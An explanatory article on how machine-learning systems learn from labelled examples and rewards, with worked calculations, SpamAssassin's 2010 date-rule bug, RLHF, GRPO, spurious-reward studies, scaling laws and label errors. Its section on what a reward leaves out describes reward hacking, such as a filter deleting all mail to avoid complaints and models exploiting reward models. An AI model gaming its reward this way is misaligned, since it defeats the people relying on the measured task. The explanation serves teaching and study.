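# How machines learn from labelled examples and rewards, and why their errors are hard to explain

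## How does a machine learn a task from labelled examples instead of a program?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems whose behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Its most widely used form is supervised learning. People collect inputs, label each one with the answer they believe is correct, and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Most spam filters, handwriting readers and medical image classifiers are built this way, and so, in part, are the language models behind chatbots. The procedure produces a list of numbers, from two in the smallest textbook case to many billions in a large language model. Nobody chose these numbers one by one, so the system's mistakes are hard to explain in the normal way, which is to find the instruction that caused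 them.

### A mistake in a hand-written rule

At the start of 2010 Mike Cardwell, a developer in Britain, noticed that his spam filter, SpamAssassin, had given a legitimate email an oddly high score. SpamAssassin is a free program that adds up the scores of all the rules a message matches. By default, LinuxSecurity reported, a message counts as spam once the total reaches 5.0. Cardwell (2010), in *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug*, traced the high score to a rule called FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, which the filter's output listed as adding 3.2 points with the comment "The date is grossly in the future", although the date was correct. In the rules file, he found that the rule searched for the digits 20, then any digit from 1 to 9, then any digit. Whoever wrote it presumably wanted to catch forged dates, but the pattern matches every year from 2010 to 2099.

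O'Shea (2010), in *NOTICE*, warned users on behalf of the project that the rule would match most mail dated 2010 or later and add up to 3.6 points to it. The rule had four possible scores, from 2.075 to 3.554, depending on how the filter was set up, so people quoted different figures. A legitimate email now needed only about 1.5 more points from other rules to be marked as spam. Users could download a corrected rule or add one line that set its score to zero. In Ubuntu's bug entry on Launchpad, *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*, Jamie Strandboge described the repair as a one-character patch.

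In March 2008, Uhlar (2008) reported a different problem in *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, complaining that two rules penalised the same future dates twice. That November, Lee Maguire read the pattern and correctly predicted in a comment on Uhlar's report that the rule would start catching legitimate mail 14 months later. Justin Mason corrected the line in June 2009, but nobody sent the correction to people running version 3.2, as Mason admitted in the same thread on New Year's Day.

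The error was bad, but people could explain it completely. Maguire could predict it from the text of the rule, without running the filter. Anyone can predict how the repair would fail in the same way, because the corrected pattern matches 2020 and later. If everybody had forgotten about the rule, the same fault would have come back ten years later.

The filter's makers could have trained it instead of writing rules. They would have collected a hundred thousand messages from 2007 and 2008, asked people to mark each one as spam or legitimate, and let a training procedure set the points. Any message among them dated in the 2010s would have a false date and very probably be spam, so the procedure would give such dates a high score. This filter could make the same mistake on the same morning, but nobody would have written the rule, so there would be no author's intention to compare with the result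 and no comment beside the number.

### What training adjusts

A labelled example is an input paired with an answer that a person or another source has given as correct. For a spam filter, the input is an email and the label is "spam" or "legitimate". Because computers work with numbers, we represent the email as a list of word counts x, such as how often "invoice" and "prize" occur, and the label as a number y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A model is a function that turns x into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function.

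One of the simplest models still in wide use is the logistic classifier, which has one parameter, a weight, for each input. It multiplies each count by its weight, adds the products into a score z, and squeezes the score into a number p between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output p represents the probability that the message is spam. A score of zero gives 0.5, a large positive score gives nearly 1, and a large negative score gives nearly 0. (Most versions also add a constant to the score, called the bias term, but the idea is the same.) So far the classifier resembles SpamAssassin's system of adding points, but its weights come from a different source.

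To set them, the procedure needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The loss is a number that does this job. For one example the usual choice here is −ln p if the message is spam and −ln(1 − p) if it is legitimate. A spam message with p = 0.99 costs 0.01, one with p = 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with p = 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident errors are expensive. Training then looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

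L(w) = (1/n) × the sum of loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; w) over i = 1, …, n

This formula is the whole specification of the task. It contains nothing about spam, fraud or forged dates, which affect it only through the labels. If people labelled some messages wrongly, the formula's lowest point shifts towards their errors.

For any sizeable model there is no way to solve directly for the best weights, so the procedure moves towards them in small steps. The method is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter rises. Moving every parameter a little against its slope therefore lowers the loss:

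new w = old w − η × gradient

Here η (eta) is the step size, also called the learning rate. If it is too large, the weights overshoot the low point, and if it is too small, training is very slow. In practice the computer usually works out the gradient over a small batch of examples rather than all of them, updates the weights, and goes on to the next batch.

### One step by hand

The two-weight classifier starts with both weights at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The first training message contains "invoice" once and "prize" twice, and somebody has labelled it spam, so x = (1, 2) and y = 1.

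The score is 0 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0, which gives a prediction of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. For this model the gradient has a convenient form, (p − y) × x, or the size of the error times the input. That comes to (0.5 − 1) × (1, 2) = (−0.5, −1). Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and the slope for "prize" is twice as steep because the word occurs twice. The update is

(0, 0) − 0.1 × (−0.5, −1) = (0.05, 0.1)

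With the new weights, the same message scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25. The prediction rises to about 0.56 and the loss falls to about 0.58. Training repeats this step many times.

The training step changes only two weights. They contain no record of why a person labelled the message spam, or which word gave it away. The person may have relied on neither word and instead noticed that the sender's address was fake. This classifier has no input for the address, so the step would have adjusted the weights for the two words just because they were in the message.

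A second message is legitimate and contains "invoice" once and "prize" not at all, so x = (1, 0) and y = 0. The prediction is about 0.51, the gradient is about (0.51, 0), and the weights become roughly (−0.001, 0.1). The weight for "invoice" is almost exactly back to its starting value of zero, so someone reading the weights could not tell whether the word had never occurred in training or had occurred in two messages that pushed its weight in opposite directions. The second update also lowered the prediction for the first message from 0.56 to 0.55, although it did not involve that message.

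Since the weights began at zero, their final values are simply a running total:

final w = η × the sum of (yₜ − pₜ) × xₜ over all steps t

A log of every term in this sum would accurately record how a weight got its value, but it would have thousands of entries even for a modest filter. The entries also depend on one another, because each prediction pₜ comes from weights that all the earlier messages helped to set. Removing one message from the start of training would slightly change every later term.

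An owner can partly understand a learned filter by inspecting it. In a classifier this simple, each word contributes its count times its weight to the score, and the owner can print a list of these contributions. If the imaginary filter of 2008 had an input for "the year is 2010 or later", its owner could find the offending weight on New Year's Day 2010 and set it to zero, much as SpamAssassin's users did with their rule. But the owner could explain the weight's value only by pointing to all the messages the filter learned from and the order in which they came. Even this partial understanding is possible only because someone chose the inputs by hand and named them.

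### Training sets and test sets

The goal of training is generalisation, which means good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. A low average loss on the training data does not guarantee this. A program that stored every training message with its label, and guessed at random on all other messages, would make no errors on the training data but would be useless as a filter. People therefore split the examples before training. They use the training set to determine the parameters and keep the test set out of training, so that the error on the test set estimates the error on new inputs.

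The estimate holds for new inputs of the same kind. If the makers of the 2008 filter had set aside ten thousand of their messages as a test set, the filter would have passed despite its date fault, because those messages would also have come from 2007 and 2008. A forged date would have been a reliable sign of spam in the test set, just as it was in the training set.

Test sets also wear out. When developers try fifty versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score, they have in effect used the test set to make a choice, and the score of the winner flatters it. The usual remedy is a third portion of data, the validation set, for choosing between versions, so that the test set can wait until the end. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows what this takes at scale, because its developers published the training data and the code along with the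 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, made their decisions about the base models, which later training turned into chat and reasoning models, on one suite of benchmarks and kept four other benchmarks aside until release. They also searched the later training data for leaked test questions. If at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences also occurred in a training example, they removed the example, with exceptions for stock phrases and for strings of short mathematical symbols. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

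### Networks that learn their own features

The logistic classifier can only add up evidence. Suppose a message is spam only when exactly one of two words appears. No pair of weights can capture that pattern, with or without a bias term. An engineer who knew about the pattern could add a suitable input by hand, and for a long time much of the work in machine learning consisted of inventing such inputs, called features. A layered network, or neural network, puts intermediate units between the input and the output. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Two units are enough for the two-word pattern. One is positive when the first word appears without the second, the other is positive when the second appears without the first, and the output adds them. No one has to choose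 these units' weights. Training starts with random weights, computes the slope of the loss for every weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output (backpropagation), and makes the same update as in the worked step. The intermediate units end up computing whatever combinations lower the loss. These combinations are not labelled, and working out what they are from the weights is a separate research field.

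### Language models: text first, then demonstrations

A language model is a layered network that outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its first stage of training, pretraining, needs no human labellers, because the input is a stretch of text and the label is the token that came next. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The pretrained model continues text plausibly, but it isn't yet a system that answers questions, because a question on a web page may well be followed by another question.

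So developers train the model further on labelled demonstrations. The input is now a request, and the label is a complete answer of the kind they want. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on a model from the chip-maker NVIDIA, gives the formula for this stage, which uses the same loss as the spam filter. Training minimises the average of minus log p(next token, given the request and the answer so far), counting only the tokens of the answers.

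The way the loss is averaged also affects what the model learns. At first the NVIDIA developers averaged over all answer tokens in a batch, regardless of conversation. They found that training in this single stage made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short answer, so they added a second stage that averages within each conversation first and then across conversations. In a batch of two conversations with answers of 990 and 10 tokens, the short answer has 1 per cent of the weight in the loss under the first scheme and half under the second. The labels are the same in both cases, but the updates differ. An error that arose from the first scheme would therefore be due to the choice of averaging method rather than to a rule or a faulty example.

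These collections also contain less human judgement than the word "label" can suggest. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a process that expanded 565 financial questions by human experts into 366,243 question-and-answer pairs, using templates to vary the company and year. One language model wrote five candidate answers to each question, a larger one picked the best, and a third threw out pairs without a proper answer. In the Olmo 3 demonstrations, too, other language models wrote most of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues kept solutions to their Python programming problems only if they passed test cases, which another model had generated. Answers in open-ended chats have no such test to pass, so mistakes by the model that wrote them can enter the training set as correct answers.

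### How many examples

MNIST is a 1990s collection of handwritten digits that many students have used to train their first network. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The edition of ImageNet used in the 2012 competition that made layered networks famous has roughly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. The table lists these figures alongside those that Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3.

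| Collection | Training examples | The label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1990s) | 60,000 images | a digit from 0 to 9 |
| ImageNet (2012 edition) | about 1.3 million images | one of 1,000 categories |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7-billion-parameter version (2025) | 2,268,468 demonstrations | reasoning followed by an answer |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 demonstrations | a direct answer |
| Olmo 3 pretraining (2025) | 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents | the next token |

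The rows are not quite comparable. An ImageNet label is one of a thousand categories, while the label of an Olmo 3 Think demonstration may run to thousands of tokens, each with its own term in the loss. But the demonstrations are less varied than the total suggests, because about a third of them (752,997) are mathematics examples from a collection that repeats each problem sixteen times with different worked answers. That makes about 47,000 distinct mathematics problems, or more if filtering removed some of the copies.

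In the worked example, two messages were enough to obscure how one weight reached its value. Pretraining involves far more updates. Each batch for the 7-billion-parameter model held about 4 million tokens, so a single pass through the pretraining text takes over 1.4 million updates, and each update can change any of the 7 billion parameters.

More demonstrations do not always help. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong outside model, its performance fell, and they concluded that it had gained nearly all it could from imitation. The model improved when they paired each answer of the same kind with a worse one and trained it to prefer the better of the two. Training it on rewards after that improved it further.

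## What changes when a system learns from rewards?

Supervised learning needs a correct answer for every training input. For many tasks nobody has one, or there are too many good answers to list, but a person or a program can still judge an attempt. Reinforcement learning uses these judgements. The system produces an output and receives a numerical score for it, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

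The vocabulary comes from work on games and robots. An action is one choice the system makes, such as a chess move or, for a language model, the next token. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose. It is a function with parameters θ that gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in a situation s. A language model is already a policy, because it gives a probability to each possible next token. The reward is the number that rates the outcome. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a game of chess or, for a chatbot, usually one request and one answer.

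### The policy gradient

Most methods for training language models on rewards build on one update, the policy gradient:

new θ = old θ + η × (R − b) × gradient of log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. R is the reward, and b, the baseline, is the expected reward in that situation. The difference, R − b, is called the advantage. The update raises the action's probability if the reward was higher than expected and lowers it if the reward was lower, and a larger difference produces a larger change.

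The two-weight spam filter shows how close this is to supervised learning. Both weights are zero again, and the message contains "invoice" once and "prize" twice. This time the filter picks its verdict at random, using its own probability of 0.5, and a user gives it a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is 0.5, so if the filter picks "spam" and is right, the advantage is 0.5. For this model the gradient of the log-probability is (a − p) × x, where a is 1 for a verdict of spam and 0 otherwise. The gradient here is (0.5, 1), so the weights move by 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.5, 1) = (0.025, 0.05).

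Supervised training moved the weights in the same direction, twice as far. The policy gradient replaces the label y with the system's own choice a, and the reward only sets the sign and size of the step. If the filter had picked "legitimate" instead, the advantage and the gradient would both have been negative, and the weights would have moved by the same (0.025, 0.05). This happens because there are only two verdicts, so if one is wrong, the other must be right.

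### Which action earned the reward?

A chess player who loses after forty moves may have made only one bad move, and the result does not identify which one. This is the credit-assignment problem. It is severe for language models because every token is an action and an answer may contain thousands of tokens. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the simplest policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the same R − b, the reward minus a baseline.

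Over many episodes the errors partly average out. A move that occurs more often in lost games than in won ones becomes less likely on balance. But training also reinforces useless habits that happen to accompany success, and it doesn't record which actions mattered. Developers can reduce the problem by training a second model, called a value function, to estimate the likely reward from a half-finished attempt. Training then credits the steps after which the estimate rises, though the estimate can be wrong.

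### Rewards from human comparisons

Some tasks, such as writing a polite refusal or a short story about a bear, have no automatic test. For these, developers train a model to predict human judgements and use its predictions as the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made the method well known. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

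They began with supervised training on demonstrations: about 13,000 prompts, meaning requests to the model, each with an answer that a contractor had written.

Next they collected comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts. The model wrote between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these pairs they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score r. The scores have to fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to turn the results of paired contests into ratings:

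P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer the contractor preferred. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift all the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero.

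In the final stage the model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody supplied labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a version of the policy gradient called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raised the probability of answers with high scores. The quantity it maximised was

r(prompt, answer) − β × log(π_new(answer) / π_demo(answer))

where π_demo is the model after the demonstrations. The subtracted term grows when the new model favours answers that the earlier one would hardly ever have written. It is there because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and a policy that moves far outside that range can find text with a high score that no contractor would like.

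Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the judgements that the reward was meant to copy were inconsistent, and it copied them imperfectly. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, and reward models trained on some of them predicted the preferences of the others 69.6 per cent of the time. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and avoiding harm first when judging the finished models. Those instructions could partly explain why InstructGPT complied with a dubious request. The rest of the explanation lies in tens of thousands of rankings, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and the answers that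 the policy happened to try.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Mathematics and programming allow a simpler reward, because a program can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek that *Nature* published in September 2025, describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from such rewards without any demonstrations. For a mathematics problem, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, the developers ran the code against test cases. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but neither reward depended on whether that reasoning was sound.

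On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it went back over its steps more often. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning, because the reward did not depend on language. For the later R1 model, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and the model became slightly worse at the tasks.

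DeepSeek's training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It needs no value function. To find out what reward to expect on a question, it has the model answer the question several times (16 times, for R1-Zero) and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two answers in a group of eight are right and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question in that round.

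Every token of a right answer gets the same +1.73. If one of the two right answers contains a sign error in its third line and another in its ninth that cancels the first, both errors become more likely. If one of the wrong answers is correct until it drops a digit in the last line, all of its sound reasoning becomes less likely by the same factor as the mistake.

How developers average matters here too, as it did in NVIDIA's supervised training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula in which each answer's contribution is an average over its tokens. A token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the downward push it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000.

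### Do rewards teach, or bring out what is already there?

If the reward were the main source of what a model learns, poor rewards should produce poor models. Several experiments in 2025 did not fit this expectation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. (One problem does not mean one attempt. Each training step used 1,024 answers to it, so a thousand steps involved about a million attempts.)

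Training on another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, worked equally well. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.699, and 57.8 per cent of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70. Only 6.3 per cent matched the dataset's label of 12.8. Training therefore rewarded 12.8 and penalised the more accurate 12.7, but the model's MATH-500 score still doubled.

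Wang and colleagues then varied the label and the loss for this problem. The model scored 74.8 per cent with the usual set-up. It scored 57.0 when the label was 4, a wrong answer it sometimes gave, and 64.4 when the label was the absurd 929725. When they removed the reward and kept only a term in the loss that encourages varied output, it scored 63.4. About 27 of the 39 points gained with the usual set-up therefore required no information about right and wrong answers. Some of the gain came from tidier output. Before training, the model answered one test problem by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave a result. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to repairs of this sort, even when the model is trained on the full set of problems. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), found that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved answers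 in physics, chemistry and biology.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and made the rewards meaningless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model from the same family, which scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
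| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed about the same or got worse with the meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues looked for what made Qwen different and found that it often wrote Python code in its reasoning, without running it. It did so in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in about 90 per cent or more afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it.

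These figures give a rough estimate of how much the shift towards code raised the score. If 65 per cent of answers use code and have the higher accuracy, and the other 35 per cent have the lower, the overall score is 49.4 per cent, which matches the starting score. Raising the share of code to 90 per cent, with nothing else changed, would have raised the score to about 58. With random rewards it rose to about 71, so the shift towards code explains perhaps eight of the 21 points gained, and other changes must account for the rest.

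Rewards assigned by coin toss can still favour some habits over others. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, as the reason. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, such as a fifth, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further. A token with probability 0.1 reaches this limit at 0.12, but one with probability 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. Upward updates to the more probable token therefore always count in full, while downward updates can still hit the lower limit. As a result, random updates that should cancel out tend to strengthen what the model already does.

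The numbers are open to doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including both of these, and found that most gave the untrained model a much lower score than Alibaba's own releases or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review by a chip-maker's research group, puts the starting score in the coin-toss experiment at 64.3 instead of 49.4. From that starting score, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14, roughly twice as much, though this comparison mixes two test set-ups. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by Shao's own group, reports that adding one irrelevant piece of text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training.

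The MATH-500 test may also have leaked into Qwen's pretraining text. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem. Without seeing the rest, it completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. On these, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They concluded that meaningless rewards had merely helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, are consistent with this conclusion.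 Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Memorised answers are probably not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated problems to compare two copies of OLMo 2 saved during training. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. In each of 16 runs, both copies learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. In one condition, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. In the other, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference in gains must come from the models.

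With random rewards, the later copy gained an average of 4.5 points across sixteen runs, but 4.2 of those points came from a single run that rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. The other fifteen gained less than half a point each on average. Random rewards can therefore improve a prepared model greatly, but they usually don't. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey from October, still lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and describes the question as open.

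On this evidence, much of what short training runs on small models achieved came from bringing out abilities, habits or memories the models had acquired in pretraining. The new arithmetic problems show that correct rewards add something beyond that, and R1-Zero's 10,400 steps on a far larger model may have added much more. Anyone investigating an error may therefore need to look beyond the reward, because a bad habit that training on rewards made common may have come from pretraining text that the reward's developers never saw. Testing a model before training may not reveal the problem either. Mao and colleagues found that two copies of OLMo 2, both with an accuracy of 3.5 per cent before training, reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs under the same correct rewards.

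### What a reward leaves out

An ImageNet label identifies the correct category out of a thousand. If a model instead guesses a category and learns only that the guess was wrong, 999 candidates remain, and an untrained model would guess wrong nearly every time. The difference in information is larger for written answers. A thousand-token demonstration gives a target for each token, while a reward gives one number for the whole answer. That number doesn't show which line was wrong or what should replace it, and it doesn't distinguish a sound argument from one that reached the right answer by luck.

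It also allows reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what people meant the reward to measure. (A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is a separate fault.) Suppose a spam filter gets a reward of 1 for every message the user doesn't complain about. People complain about spam in their inbox, but seldom about a legitimate email they never saw. A filter that deletes everything will collect almost the full reward, and the policy gradient will push it towards doing so. With labelled examples, every deleted legitimate message would have raised the loss.

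The owner could repair this reward after noticing the missing mail. Reward models are harder to repair because nobody wrote the parameters that produce their scores. DeepSeek's developers did not use reward models for mathematics and programming, because they had found that a model learns to exploit them during large-scale training. For general requests, they had no automatic check to use instead. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they therefore added rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

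## Why do errors remain after tens of thousands of examples?

More training data usually makes a model more accurate, but each gain takes more data than the last. Some errors remain however much data of the same kind is added, because making them raises the model's score in training or never lowers it.

### The price of halving the error

At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time. They then measured the error on examples they had kept out of training. In all four fields it fell along a power law:

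error = α × m^(−β)

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant, and β sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as many examples. For image classification on ImageNet, β was 0.309, so each halving takes about 9.4 times as much data. The table applies this exponent to an imaginary classifier that is wrong 20 per cent of the time after 10,000 examples.

| Training examples | Error rate | Extra examples for each point removed since the row above |
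|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | – |
| 94,000 | 10% | 8,400 |
| 888,000 | 5% | 159,000 |
| 8.4 million | 2.5% | 3.0 million |
| 79 million | 1.25% | 56 million |

Speech recognition had nearly the same exponent (0.299). For translation it was about 0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. Existing theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would require only four times or twice as much data, respectively. Hestness and colleagues could not explain the gap. Better network designs lowered the multiplier α but did not change the exponent β. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) lists several later studies that also found power laws in vision and language.

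The law breaks down for very small and very large datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, Hestness and colleagues expected the error to reach a floor that more data would not lower, because some labels are wrong and some inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. They saw this floor in toy problems but had not yet reached it in a real one.

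### A plateau at 60,000 photographs

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google came closer to such a floor in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016). They trained networks to find diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. A panel of 54 eye doctors and senior trainees graded each of the 128,175 training photographs three to seven times. One of the test sets contained 8,788 usable photographs, of which 683 showed disease serious enough for a referral. At the stricter of its two settings, the system missed 66 of these and raised 150 false alarms, so it was wrong on about 2.5 per cent of the photographs.

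Gulshan and colleagues repeated the training with smaller collections, from 208 to 103,698 photographs. Performance levelled off at around 60,000, of which about 17,000 showed disease that needed a referral. The system may not have reached its limit, because all the photographs came from the same pool of clinics, and Gulshan and colleagues thought that photographs from new clinics might still improve it.

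Disagreement among the doctors may explain part of the plateau. In this test set, the correct answer was the majority verdict of eight specialists. On the photographs that needed a referral, the specialists' average agreement was 77.7 per cent, and all eight agreed on only 19.6 per cent of them. The specialists may well have disagreed about some of the 66 missed photographs.

Gulshan and colleagues found that collecting more doctors' grades for each training photograph did not improve performance. But when they kept only one grade per photograph in the validation set, which they used to choose settings, performance fell by 36 per cent. A doctor's mistake on one training photograph has little effect among tens of thousands of others, but unreliable grades in the validation set can lead developers to choose a worse version of the system.

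### Wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked the labels in the test data of ten widely used collections. A program flagged doubtful labels by comparing them with a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong by this test. The true figure may be higher because nobody reviewed the labels that the program had passed.

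The rate of label errors ranged from 0.15 per cent in MNIST to about 10 per cent in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers commonly use for testing, 2,916 labels failed the workers' check, though not all were plain mistakes. The workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 images, accepted both labels for 597, accepted neither for 293, and reached no majority for the other 598.

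Random mistakes in training labels do limited harm, because they push the parameters in different directions and the correct labels outnumber them. Systematic mistakes do more harm. If labellers often mistake one animal for another, training fits that confusion like any other pattern in the data, and more labels from the same people make the pattern clearer.

Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors were systematic and that larger models reproduced them more closely. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, the large network NASNet scored higher than the much smaller ResNet-18 when judged by the original labels, but lower when judged by the corrected ones. Correcting the labels did not change the models' ranking over the whole test set. But if the share of mislabelled images had been 6 per cent higher, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

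### Rare cases

If one eye photograph in 20,000 shows some unusual condition, a collection of 60,000 will contain about three such photographs. Getting all three wrong barely raises the network's average loss, because they are only 0.005 per cent of the examples. Doubling the collection adds about three more, but it also brings in even rarer conditions.

Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate how much a sample has missed, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next example will be of a new kind is roughly the share of examples so far that are the only one of their kind. If 300 of the 60,000 photographs each show something that no other photograph shows, about one new photograph in 200 will show something that the collection lacks.

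Labels can also leave out conditions that are not rare. The graders in Gulshan and colleagues' study labelled only diabetic eye disease, so the system may miss other diseases of the retina even if its training data contained many photographs of them.

### Shortcuts that the test rewards

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of layered networks are symptoms of a single problem. The networks learn shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. The researchers saw parallels in education and animal psychology, and suspected that shortcuts are common to learning systems in general.

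*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Winkler and colleagues found that the network relied strongly on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous.

Suppose such a network would be right 90 per cent of the time using the lesion alone and 95 per cent using the ink as well. The test photographs come from the same clinics and have the same marks, so a network that ignored the ink would score five points lower. Ten times as many photographs from these clinics would only strengthen the evidence that the ink is useful. But the network is meant to help with the diagnosis before any doctor has drawn a mark. A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective had also learned a pattern that was really in its data.

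In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported a similar fault in networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The networks looked accurate on X-rays from the same sources as their training data but did worse on those from other hospitals, because they relied partly on features such as text markers on the image instead of signs of disease.

### The same test score from different networks

In the ink example, the wrong network scores higher on the test. Often, though, many different networks score equally well and training returns one of them more or less by chance, a problem called underspecification.

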